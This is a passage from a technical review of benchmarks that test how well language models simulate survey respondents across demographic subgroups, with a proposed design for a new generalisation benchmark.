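The most direct remedy is oversampling, or interviewing more people from small groups than a random sample would include. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, an ordinary random survey needs 20,000 respondents to reach 400 of its members. Oversampling avoids most of those interviews, but the pollster has to find the group's members first. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, describe this as particularly costly for panels recruited from random home addresses. The extra respondents must also count for less in the national result, which lowers its effective sample size.

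Pooling several waves of a survey costs much less, since the interviews already exist. But it works only for questions that pollsters have repeated, and it assumes that opinion hasn't changed between waves. A question written to test a simulation on something new has been asked in only one wave. In a panel, the waves also contain many of the same people. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided 15 Pew waves into two sets, 84 percent of the people in the smaller set were also in the larger one. Asking the same 30 Black Republicans again reduces the noise in their individual answers but doesn't make the sample any larger.

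Many researchers exclude groups below a minimum size. Rennard and Xypolopoulos required 20 respondents, and Kumagae and Kaneko required 100. A higher minimum makes scores less noisy but excludes the groups people most want to simulate. The roughly 30 Black Republicans in a Pew wave would meet the minimum of 20 but not the minimum of 100.

A low minimum group size is easier to defend when the result is averaged over many groups and questions. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos raised their minimum from 20 to 200 respondents, the share of GPT-4o-mini's contests won by a single attribute fell only from 78.4 to 77.3 percent. A minimum of 20 would be far too low for judging one group's answer to one question.

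Multilevel regression with post-stratification estimates small groups' opinions without new interviews. The researcher first fits a regression that predicts answers from attributes such as age, race and education. It is multilevel because it estimates the effects for all groups together and pulls each group's estimate toward the general pattern, most strongly where the group has few respondents. Post-stratification then weights the cell estimates by each cell's share of the population. In a simple version, the estimate for a cell is

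$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,\bar{y} + (1-\lambda)\,m, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average answer of the cell's $n$ respondents, $m$ is the regression's prediction from their attributes, $\sigma$ is the spread of answers within the cell, and $\tau$ is how far cells' true averages typically lie from the regression's predictions.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 25 points and $\tau$ is 5. With 100 respondents, $\lambda$ is 0.80, so the estimate relies mostly on the cell's own answers. With 8 respondents, $\lambda$ is only 0.24. If the members of that small cell really feel 10 points warmer toward a group than their attributes predict, the estimate will on average include only 2.4 of those points. A simulation that captured the full difference would appear wrong by 7.6 points, while one that missed it would appear wrong by only 2.4.

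Smoothed estimates are therefore a risky reference for testing whether a simulation captures what is distinctive about a combined group, because they can erase those differences. The loss may often be small, since the separate effects of real people's attributes nearly add up in the Pew data. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend using smoothing as a competing method to simulation, which avoids the problem if the scoring uses separate human answers. Post-stratification also requires population counts for every cell, and the US census doesn't record party or religion.

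### Inconsistent answers and biased surveys

Sampling noise comes from which people happened to take the survey, but the same person may also answer differently when asked again. *Instability in American Public Attitudes toward Jews* used repeated interviews with the same Americans and found that non-Jews' attitudes toward Jews were considerably less stable than their attitudes toward Muslims, Democrats or Republicans. Respondents in Simmons and Savinov's experiment rated all four groups, among others. The paper attributes the instability to many people having no firm attitude and answering partly at random.

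This inconsistency needs no separate correction when scoring a group's average rating, because it is already included in the spread of answers and its random variation averages out as the group grows. But it limits how accurately any simulation can predict one person's answer, however many people take the survey, so studies of digital twins compare the twins' accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers. A low retest score explains little of the error in a large group's average, though it can explain errors in predicting individual answers.

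Bias in the human survey is more serious than noise, because adding respondents doesn't reduce it. Mercer and Lau compared six online samples of about 5,000 US adults each with official statistics on subjects such as employment, health and government benefits. Three samples came from panels recruited at random, and three were opt-in, with members who had signed up through advertisements or websites. Pew runs one of the randomly recruited panels, so it has an interest in the result. The table shows the average error in percentage points on 25 questions.

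| Group | Randomly recruited panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Black adults | 3.8 | 7.2 |

Much of the opt-in error appears to come from bogus respondents, who answer carelessly or falsely to collect a reward. They often say yes to everything, and many seem to falsely claim to be young or Hispanic. The opt-in samples overestimated by 24 percentage points the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who had received food stamps. A simulation that described young adults correctly would score badly against these answers, while a model trained on similar data might score well by reproducing the false ones.

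Screening removes only some bogus respondents. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that 10 percent of the 11,114 people in a 2024 opt-in survey said they had visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who said yes to that or to any of three similar trap questions cut the share who agreed with almost everything from 7 to 1 percent. But 7 percent of the remaining respondents gave nonsensical or otherwise problematic answers to an open-ended question. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter file raised the share who agreed with almost everything to 12 percent, mostly because it excluded honest people who had declined to give their details.

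A survey can be biased even when everyone answers honestly, if the people who take part differ from those who don't. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) calculated the effective sample size of a large 2024 US election survey from its actual error. In the biggest states, the survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample less than 1 percent of its size.

A noise floor can't reveal this kind of bias, because both halves of a biased sample share it. Official statistics can, but only for facts such as employment or benefits. Even the randomly recruited panels in Mercer and Lau's comparison overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because politically active people were more likely to take part in the panels. There are no official figures for how warmly people feel toward a group or whether they want a library, so researchers can't measure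 this bias directly on the opinion questions that simulations usually have to answer.

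## What do existing benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

Most benchmarks test whether a model can state how a broad group answered a survey question whose results are already public. A few test small groups defined by a combination of traits, or questions and groups that were missing from the training data, but none tests all of these together. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare models that they would otherwise test on different surveys with different measures.

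### How SimBench works

SimBench, which Hu and colleagues released in October 2025, is the broadest benchmark. It converts 20 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions, each paired with the share of people who chose each option. Besides opinion surveys, the datasets cover moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality tests, factual quizzes and ratings of jokes. The participants come from more than 130 countries, but every question is in English, even if the original survey used another language.

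The conversion produced almost 11 million pairs of a question and a group, so Hu and colleagues selected two smaller sets. The population set has 7,167 cases, each pairing a question with all of a dataset's respondents, with at most 500 questions per dataset. The group set has 6,343 cases from five large surveys: OpinionQA, Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, the European Social Survey and the ISSP. Each group is defined by one attribute, such as being aged 30 to 49, and has at least 300 respondents.

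The score compares the model's error with that of giving every option an equal share. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ equal shares, the basic form is

$$S(P,Q) = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

Suppose 60 percent of people support a new library and 40 percent oppose it, and the model predicts 70 and 30. The prediction and an even 50–50 split are both 0.10 away from the human answers, so the score is 0 even though the model predicts the right majority. If people were split exactly 50–50, the formula would divide by zero.

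Hu and colleagues therefore divide by an average over the whole dataset. For case $i$ in dataset $D$,

$$S_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P_i,Q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D}\mathrm{TV}(P_j,U_j)}\right)$$

The change matters a lot for single questions. The last column below uses a divisor of 0.335, the average for the population set.

| Human answers | Prediction | Distance | Per-question score | Score with average divisor |
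|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 70/30 | 0.10 | 0 | 70 |
| 60/40 | 50/50 | 0.10 | 0 | 70 |
| 95/5 | 85/15 | 0.10 | 78 | 70 |
| 95/5 | 50/50 | 0.45 | 0 | −34 |

With the average divisor, an error of a given size lowers the score by the same amount on every question in a dataset. But a prediction of equal shares for every answer option then scores 0 only on average, and can score 70 on one question and −34 on another. A SimBench score is therefore meaningful for a dataset but not for a single question.

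Sampling noise in the human answers also makes a perfect score unattainable. In one dataset, which asks people to choose between two gambles, an average of only 17 people answered each question. If the population were evenly divided, a simulation that predicted the true shares would still be about 0.10 away from the recorded answers on average, as far as the 70/30 prediction in the example. Noise matters much less in the opinion surveys, which have thousands of respondents per question. SimBench reports no noise floor, so users can't tell how much a better model could improve on a given score.

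### What SimBench found

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score of the 45 models, 40.80 out of 100, which means its error was about 59 percent of the error from predicting equal shares for every answer. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, and DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight model, scored 34.52. Ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude's score to 39.46 and raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99.

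The overall score averages very different tasks, so a pollster would learn more from the scores on survey questions. Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, scoring up to about 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse on moral dilemmas and gambles. On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and how funny jokes are, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share.

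Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. This training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but lowered them where people are most divided. Some of the difference may come from using a different read-out method for each kind of model.

### What the group scores show

Hu and colleagues measured how much harder it is to simulate a single group than the whole population by scoring five leading models on the same questions for both. The table shows how much the score changed, with 95 percent margins of error.

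| Attribute that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 ± 1.59 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 ± 1.28 |
| Religion | −4.83 ± 1.16 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 ± 1.23 |
| Urban or rural residence | −3.17 ± 0.82 |
| Employment | −3.03 ± 0.82 |
| Education | −2.55 ± 0.99 |
| Marital status | −1.80 ± 0.87 |
| Age | −1.50 ± 0.85 |
| Gender | −1.24 ± 0.72 |

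Comparing how well models simulate groups and whole populations requires using the same questions for both. Claude's average distance from the human answers was 0.183 on the group set and 0.197 on the population set, but this doesn't show that groups are easier to simulate, because the group set contains only surveys, the kind of task that models do best.

Noise probably explains little of the largest drops. A perfect simulation of 300 people would be about 0.04 away from their answers to a question with four equally popular options, by Rennard and Xypolopoulos's formula. If noise and model error are independent, so that their squares add, noise of that size would lower Claude's score by about 1 point. That is small compared with the drop for religious practice but similar to the drops for age and gender. The groups of men and women each have far more than 300 people, though, so noise should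 affect their scores less.

Like other average errors, the drop does not show whether a model erases the differences between groups or exaggerates them. A flat baseline, which predicts the whole population's answers for every group, would at least show whether the model gains accuracy by predicting different answers for different groups. SimBench has the population data for this baseline, but the only baseline it includes gives each answer option an equal share.

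### How SimBench chose its group questions

For the group set, Hu and colleagues favoured the questions in each survey whose answers varied most between groups. This makes the test harder, since a model can't do well by giving every group the same answer. They therefore consider the measured drops a likely upper bound.

Ranking questions this way can also select noise. Observed differences between groups are partly due to chance, and the top-ranked questions will tend to be those where chance made the groups look further apart. With 300 respondents per group, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.9 points between groups on an evenly split yes–no question. If the observed standard deviation is 10 points, noise accounts for only about 8 percent of the variance. With 20 respondents per group, the standard deviation from chance alone would be 11.2 points, so the ranking could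 be mostly noise. The method is therefore reasonable for SimBench's large groups but would be risky for small ones.

A more serious consequence is that the group set contains few questions on which groups agree, so it is poorly suited to detecting invented differences between groups like those in *When Synthetic Users Fail*.

SimBench leaves out combined groups because they are smaller, which makes their human answers noisier. Hu and colleagues say that a reliable test would need surveys with more participants than they had. This is true of rare combinations, but probably not of their example, women aged 30 to 49. OpinionQA averages 5,339 responses per question, so if a sixth of respondents are women of that age, they would give almost 900 of those responses. SimBench could have included many common pairs of attributes without lowering its minimum of 300, though rare combinations such as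 Black Republicans would still have been excluded.

### Public answers and missing scores for newer models

SimBench gives models no human answers before the test, so it does not measure whether seeing some answers would help them predict others. It also does not show that the questions were new to the models, because the survey results may have been in their training data. Hu and colleagues consider memorisation unlikely because archives distribute most of the data as files for statistical software, and because even the best models score only about 60 on OpinionQA. Neither argument is strong for opinion surveys, since pollsters publish many results on ordinary web pages, including breakdowns by party and age, and a model that remembered some of them could still score 60.

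SimBench has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. No scores for models released in 2026 appear to have been published. In November 2026, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* still cited 40.80 as the best result, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in February 2025. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Current models would therefore probably score higher overall, but they might not reproduce differences between groups more accurately.

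Researchers can avoid the problem of published answers by using a new survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* tested preregistered hypotheses on a 2026 survey wave. For three of the four attributes tested, all but ideology, a model with no survey training predicted which questions would divide the groups and in which direction. In a pilot on the 2024 wave, the model had correctly predicted the direction of the ideological difference on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than expected from guessing.

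### OpinionQA and LLM-S³

OpinionQA, published by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues in 2023 and later incorporated into SimBench, uses Pew surveys to test how closely a model's answers match those of different groups in the United States. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models' opinions were closer to those of some groups than others, and that asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not make it much more representative. OpinionQA is still useful for comparing methods, but its answers have been public for years, so it is a weak test of whether current models can predict unknown results.

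LLM-S³, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 11 public datasets on public affairs, work and income, household behaviour, and health. Most of the data come from North America and Europe. In one task, the model receives part of a person's profile and fills in missing answers. In the other, it generates an entire dataset, with or without information about the population. The second task is closer to what a company needs when it knows a population's age and income distributions but has no individual records.

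Given no examples, GPT-4 Turbo filled in 84 percent of the multiple-choice answers correctly on the ANES and 63 percent on the General Social Survey. Zhao and colleagues compared these results with random guessing, which is easy to beat when most people choose the same option. Always guessing the most common answer would be a more informative baseline.

LLM-S³ also tests whether including human answers in the prompt helps. Averaged over the models and datasets, five examples raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from 44.5 to 45.3 percent, and lowered the score on numerical questions (higher is better) from 0.530 to 0.515. The examples could still have improved results for some groups and worsened them for others, as in Simmons and Savinov's experiment.

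### Two benchmarks from 2026

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026) adds much stronger baselines for its US and international questions. It fits four simple predictors on half of the human respondents, then tests both the predictors and the language models on people from the other half.

The main baseline is a lookup table. For a US respondent, it gives the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views, or among a broader group if fewer than 20 people match. It correctly predicted 58.9 percent of individual answers on the US questions. The best language model did no better, and logistic regression reached 62.2 percent. On the international questions, the lookup table was right about 39 percent of the time, and the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

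These baselines, like the regressions in earlier studies, learned from other people's answers to the same questions, so they could not replace a language model on a question nobody has asked.

The benchmark also tests whether a model can identify the group that most strongly supports something, a choice a marketing team might have to make. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50 percent of the US comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. Some of these mistakes would be harmless because the real groups barely differ. Others may be due to chance, since each question had only about 100 simulated respondents.

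The benchmark's "noise floor" is the share of a model's answers that change when the same prompt runs twice. On the US questions, it was 1.1 percent for Sonnet and 2.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10 percent of answers for both models, so option order had a larger effect than rerunning the prompt. These figures measure how stable the models' answers are and don't show how much the human answers would vary with a second sample of people.

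Population Fidelity, which da Silva and colleagues published in September 2026, is the only one of these benchmarks that scores combined groups directly. It defines its cells by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and combines three measures into one score:

$$\mathrm{PFS} = \left(S_{\text{acc}} \cdot S_{\text{adapt}} \cdot S_{\text{struct}}\right)^{1/3}$$

The accuracy score $S_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 minus the average error per cell. The adaptability score $S_{\text{adapt}}$ compares the typical distance between cells in the simulation with that in the survey, so a simulation with half or twice the real distance scores 0.5. The structure score $S_{\text{struct}}$ is the correlation between the two sets of distances, with negative values counted as zero.

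Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root limits how much high accuracy can make up for a lack of real group differences. For example, a simulation with scores of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.06 gets 0.33, whereas a simple average would give 0.55. The flat baseline gets zero because it shows no differences between cells. In da Silva and colleagues' results, structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of 164 combinations of model version, question and read-out method.

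Noise in the survey could explain some of this weakness. Five countries and three survey waves give at most 15 national surveys. If each had 1,500 respondents, the average cell would contain about 33 people, and the measured distances between cells would be partly random. Even a perfect simulation would then have a structure score below 1. The main results do not include the score that a second human sample would get, so it is hard to say how far a median of 0.06 is from the best possible score.

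The benchmark also includes a small test of new questions. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from Germany or Mexico, leaving out the four test questions. Overall, training on the German answers raised the combined score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23. Training on the Mexican answers raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23. For Mexican respondents, training on the Mexican answers brought the models' average answers closer to the real ones but slightly lowered the combined score.

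In this example, training improved the overall match but not the match on differences between groups. This is unsurprising because the training used each country's aggregate answers, which contain no information about how groups within the country differ.

### The benchmarks compared

In the table, "new questions" and "new groups" mean that the benchmark gives a model some human answers, in the prompt or in training, and then tests it on questions or groups whose answers it did not receive. The last column describes Suh and colleagues' tests with SubPOP.

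| | SimBench | OpinionQA | LLM-S³ | *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Population Fidelity | SubPOP tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups scored | Single attributes, in five surveys | Single attributes | Whole datasets | Single attributes: five in the US data, four in the international data | Up to 687 cells | 22 familiar and 23 new groups, single attributes |
| Combined groups | No | No | In profiles only | In profiles only | Yes, seven attributes | No |
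| New questions | No | No | Missing answers in a profile | No | Four, for fine-tuned models | Yes, 133 plus about 500 |
| New groups | No | No | No | No | No separate test | Yes, 23 |
| Human noise floor | No | Left to users | No | No | Not in main results | Yes |
| Simple baselines | Equal shares | Left to users | Random guessing | Most common answer, lookup table, regression, random forest | Flat baseline | Equal shares |
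| Countries | More than 130 | United States | Mostly North America and Europe | United States, and 63 countries | Five | United States |

Existing benchmarks only partly meet Simmons and Savinov's 2024 call for fine-grained tests of generalisation. Several now score groups separately, and Population Fidelity covers hundreds of small combined groups. The SubPOP tests cover new questions and new groups together, including questions from another institution's survey.

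The tests with the most detailed groups have few questions, and those with many new questions have broad groups. Population Fidelity has only four questions, so the choice of topics may heavily affect its results. Most of SubPOP's new groups are additional values of familiar attributes. No benchmark in the table leaves out a combined group, such as young renters, and then tests the model on that group's answers to a new question.

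Researchers also need both a human noise floor and a flat baseline to tell whether a low score for a small group reflects a bad simulation or too few human respondents. The SubPOP tests have only the first, and Population Fidelity has only the second in its main results.

Some tests outside these benchmarks hold out entire studies or tasks, but they measure different things. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on 63 social science experiments and tested it on 15 others. Those tests measure how well it predicts the effects of experimental treatments, not the opinions of demographic groups. Twin-2K-500 holds out 88 questions, but its main score measures accuracy for individuals rather than groups.

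None of the benchmarks in the table measures how adding a few known answers to the prompt changes the error for each group, as the comparison behind the 2024 call did. So they don't show whether a current model would repeat GPT-3.5's pattern, in which a group's own answers improved predictions for white respondents and worsened them for Black respondents.

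## What would a benchmark of subgroup generalisation contain?

A benchmark of subgroup generalisation would need survey records with enough members of small groups, new questions whose answers nobody has published, and separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar questions and groups. Simmons and Savinov called for such benchmarks but did not design one. Several parts of the design below come from published work, and the rest is inference from the evidence on simulated respondents.

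### A grid of questions and groups

The organisers would divide the questions into supplied and held-out ones, and do the same with the groups. A simulator would receive the supplied groups' answers to the supplied questions and no other human answers. It would then predict every group's answers to every question. In the library example, the grid could look like this:

| | Parks, buses and taxes (supplied) | Library (held out) |
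|---|---|---|
| Age groups (supplied) | Familiar question, familiar group | New question |
| Renters and homeowners (held out) | New group | New question and new group |

In the top left part, a simulator could copy the answers it received, so the organisers should supply the answers from half of each group's members and score the predictions against the other half's answers. This part measures fidelity, and the other three measure generalisation.

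Researchers who predict whether a drug will act on a protein already use such a grid, because the drug, the protein or both can be new. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) makes a separate test set for each of the four cases. *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions* warns that the choice of case can by itself produce overoptimistic results. *ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark for interactions between two drugs, uses one training set to test pairs in which both drugs, one or neither appeared in the training data, so the amount of training data can't explain a difference in scores.

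Suppose two simulators have these errors, in percentage points. The figures are invented.

| Part of the grid | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, familiar group | 6 | 2 |
| New question, familiar group | 6 | 5 |
| Familiar question, new group | 6 | 5 |
| New question, new group | 6 | 12 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

A and B look equally good on average, and B would do much better on a test of fidelity alone. But a council that has never asked about the library and has no data on renters would get twice the error from B. B is the better choice only if the council already has answers to the question or data from the group.

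B's error of 12 could also mean that the new questions or groups are harder to predict. To check this, the organisers would run both simulators again without any supplied answers. If each then had an error of 8 in the last part of the grid, the supplied answers would have reduced A's error by 2 points and increased B's by 4. B would have applied patterns from the familiar groups and questions to new ones where those patterns don't hold.

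### Holding out whole question sets and attributes

A random split would test very little generalisation. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Effective and Efficient LLM Social Survey Simulation* (2026) randomly assigns 20 percent of its recorded answers to the test set. For the ANES, this leaves 16,000 training answers from 88 people to 332 questions, an average of about 182 per person and 48 per question. Almost every test answer therefore involves a person and a question that also appear in the training data.

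Splitting by question is better but can leave near-copies among both the supplied and held-out questions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* suggests that supplying more questions helped partly because the model could infer attitudes to topics related to the held-out ones. A stricter rule would hold out every question on a topic, then remove any supplied question similar in meaning to a held-out one. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) holds out a whole survey wave, training on two waves of Pew's panel and testing on a third with questions absent from the training data. This is simpler, but the training and test waves can still cover related topics.

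Splitting respondents and groups between training and test data needs similar care. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) assigns each respondent to one or the other before creating any question-and-answer records, so no one appears in both. It also tests combinations of attributes that were absent from training. With eight attributes, however, its 700 sampled training respondents had 678 different profiles, so nearly any new person has an unseen combination. Holding out everyone with a particular pair of attributes, such as all young renters, is a harder test because no training respondent has both.

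Holding out a whole attribute is harder still. To hold out political party, the organisers would also have to remove ideology and past vote, or the simulator could infer party from them. They would have to remove survey questions that reveal the held-out attribute too, such as a question about rent increases when housing status is held out.

Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) raise a reasonable objection to such strict splits in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*. They argue that completely separate test sets leave too little usable data, and that also controlling for similar items makes the test too conservative. If a survey benchmark holds out half of the questions and half of the groups, only a quarter of the question-group pairs combine a held-out question with a held-out group. Holding out half of the countries as well leaves an eighth.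 Most users also have some related data, so the hardest part of the grid may not describe their situation. These are good reasons to publish the four parts separately and to distinguish new combinations from new attributes, but they don't justify a random split.

Ahmadian and colleagues also show that an easy split can let a method score well by using a shortcut. On a standard test of drug–protein predictions, a method that ignored the drug performed about as well as sophisticated models. When the researchers balanced the test so that this shortcut no longer worked, the method performed close to chance. The equivalent shortcut in a survey is the flat baseline, so the benchmark needs questions that groups answer differently as well as questions they answer alike.

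### Which people to survey and which groups to score

The organisers need individual records, because published tables rarely cover combinations of attributes. They also need to interview all groups in the same way and at the same time. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows why with an example from face recognition. In a US government test, systems failed to match two photos of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the gap may have come from differences in the time between the photos. In a survey, a similar false difference could arise if one group mostly answered by phone or after a major news event.

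The benchmark has to choose between covering many groups and measuring a few reliably. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test stated hypotheses and aim for conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which do not. They consider confirmatory evaluations most feasible for a small number of important groups. A survey benchmark could do both by publishing two lists before anyone runs a simulator:

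- A confirmatory list of perhaps 15 small groups, each oversampled to an effective size of 400 people. That is enough to detect an error of about 7 points on a single yes–no question.
- An exploratory list of every group defined by one or two attributes with an effective size of at least 100. Results for these groups would suggest where to look next, and would not support a claim about any one group on one question.

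The confirmatory list would require 6,000 interviews per country, or fewer if the groups overlap. Oversampling is most efficient for held-out groups, because the simulator receives none of their answers, so the organisers can use every interview for scoring.

Even the exploratory list would leave out many combinations. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that researchers usually drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". It instead uses a regression to estimate a system's performance for each group, which was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. The benchmark could publish such estimates, labelled as estimates, for groups with fewer than 100 people.

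Hu and colleagues used only English questions in SimBench so that differences in language ability would not affect the scores. But a user simulating Nigerians who answer in Hausa needs a model that can both understand Hausa and predict their answers. The main score should therefore use the language of the original interview, with an English version to show how much of the error comes from language. The list of attributes should also vary by country. Caste matters in India, for example, but most US surveys don't record it.

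### New questions and secret answers

The surest way to rule out memorised answers is to record a simulator's predictions before people have answered the questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* did this for 22 questions that were new to a local US survey in 2026. Its simulated respondents were based on 1,271 participants in the 2025 survey, and 1,161 people later answered the new survey. The predicted ranking of questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the real ranking. When the questions were ranked by the size of the gap between Black and White residents, the correlation was 0.68. Correlations between rankings don't measure the size of the errors, so a benchmark should record the full predicted distribution of answers for every group in advance.

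Organisers who can't run their own survey could collect predictions before a pollster releases its individual records. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 168* page says that these records become public "after a period of time". This works only for results that Pew hasn't already reported, such as the answers of people who belong to an unusual combination of groups.

Keeping the test set private afterwards would stop developers from training on it. But outsiders could not check it for mistakes, and they would have to trust the organisers, who may sell simulations or human surveys. A reasonable compromise is a public practice set from old surveys and a private test set of new questions, with the questions and answers published after each round as far as privacy rules allow. The main drawback is that every round needs a new survey.

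Participants can also work out the secret answers from their scores. If a participant predicts that 100 percent of a group will choose option A, the total variation distance is 1 minus the real share that chose A. A few submissions would therefore reveal the whole distribution. The organisers should limit the number of submissions and return only averages over many questions until the round ends.

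### Archive rules

Data archives restrict what researchers can give to a language model. These rules matter most for digital twins, which need an individual's earlier answers.

| Archive | Rule for language models |
|---|---|
| ICPSR, a large US archive | No data to models that retain what users provide. With permission, public-use data can go to models that retain nothing, and restricted data only to such models on an isolated network |
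| UK Data Service | No uploads to online tools without written permission. The ban does not cover models that run entirely on the researcher's own device |
| GESIS, a German archive | No uploads to online generative AI |

The first rule comes from ICPSR (2024), and the second from the UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026), which adds that the archive often grants permission when the risk is low. GESIS treats an upload to a service such as ChatGPT as a transfer of data to a third party. It plans to finish moving to its new terms by the end of 2026.

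A benchmark could comply by giving commercial models only published group percentages and using local open-weight models to test methods that use individual records. This would make the two kinds of system harder to compare. A new survey would avoid the problem if its participants consented to the use of their answers in commercial models.

The benchmark's organisers would need permission from ICPSR to redistribute its data, but not to link to a study's page. They could therefore publish code that builds the practice set from files each user downloads. Hu and colleagues instead used only datasets whose licences allow redistribution, but with this approach licensing partly determines which populations a benchmark covers.

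Small groups also create a privacy problem. The UK Data Service forbids publishing percentages that rest on only one or two people, and advises a minimum of ten when several tables come from the same data. Some studies require 30. In a group of 20, an option that one person chose would appear as 5 percent, which breaks the first rule. The Service's guide allows researchers to combine such a figure with others or report it as zero, but either would alter the answers used for scoring. For small groups, it would be better to keep the exact answers private and publish only the scores.

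### What to report

For every group and each part of the grid, the benchmark should report:

| Result | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Error | Distance from the human answers, with a 95 percent interval and the noise floor |
| Gain from conditioning | Error without the supplied answers minus error with them |
| Skill | 1 minus the simulator's error divided by a baseline's error |

Skill works like the SimBench score of Hu and colleagues. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the simulator does no better than the baseline. If a simulator has an average error of 6 points and the flat baseline has one of 14 points, the simulator's skill is 1 − 6/14, or 0.57. As in SimBench, the organisers should average the baseline's errors over questions before dividing.

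*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* points out that groups' results are not independent, because the groups overlap. The organisers should therefore calculate the intervals by resampling whole respondents, so that each person's answers count in every group they belong to.

The benchmark needs flat, additive and regression baselines because they can give different results for a held-out group. In the earlier example of a town with four equally large groups, support for the library is 80 percent among young renters, 60 percent among young homeowners and older renters, and 40 percent among older homeowners. If the survey reached no young renters, it would show 60 percent support among young people, 60 percent among renters and 53.3 percent overall. For young renters, the flat baseline would predict 53.3 percent and the additive baseline would predict 60 + 60 −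 53.3 = 66.7 percent. A regression on the three remaining groups would estimate that being young and renting each add 20 points, and would correctly predict 80 percent.

If the supplied data don't record housing status, no additive prediction is possible. A regression could still predict renters' answers from their ages and incomes if the organisers supplied those.

All three baselines need human answers to the question they predict, so for held-out questions the organisers could fit them to the half of the new survey not used for scoring. A second flat baseline could use the simulator's own prediction for the whole population as the prediction for every group. If this baseline is more accurate than the simulator's group predictions, the differences the simulator predicts between groups make its predictions less accurate overall.

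Rennard and Xypolopoulos propose that any audit of simulated respondents report the noise in the human answers, repeat the main results on separate halves of the data, and compare any similarity score with the score an unrelated attribute would produce. In their data, the error pattern for an unrelated attribute had a median similarity of 0.84 to the error pattern for a pair of attributes, so a score of 0.84 would not indicate whether the model used either attribute in the pair.

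### Finding the worst-served group

Machine-learning researchers often report accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, because a good average can obscure poor results for one group. With many groups, however, the worst result partly reflects chance. Suppose a simulator's true error is 6 points for every group, and each measured error has a standard error of 3 points. If the noise is normal and independent across groups, the largest measured error will average 10.6 points among 10 groups, 12.7 among 50 and 14.2 among 200. Adding groups to the benchmark would therefore make the simulator look worse even if it hadn't changed.

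Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common measures of how unequally a model performs across groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six overstated the inequality. For the variance, they give a simple correction. If $E_k$ is the measured error for group $k$, $\sigma_k$ is its standard error and $K$ is the number of groups, then

$$\tau^2 = \mathrm{Var}(E_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

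estimates the real variance between groups. If the measured errors have a variance of 13 and every standard error is 3, noise accounts for 9. The remaining 4 means that true errors typically differ from the average by about 2 points.

Resampling the data to get an interval adds more noise. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally well-served groups, 95 percent intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with this correction. After a second correction for the noise from resampling, over 99 percent of the intervals contained it. When the groups did differ, 93 to 95 percent contained the true variance. In a dataset on incomes, accuracy appeared to differ clearly by race and age, but after the second correction the difference could be zero. Their formula for the second correction applies to proportions, so a benchmark that scores distances between distributions would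 need a different formula.

The same reasoning helps to identify which groups are badly served. *SureMap* (2024) compares two simple ways to estimate a group's error. Measuring each group separately is noisy when groups are small, while using the overall average for every group is much more stable but hides real differences. A standard compromise treats the errors as multilevel regression treats small groups' opinions, and moves each one toward the average error $\bar{E}$:

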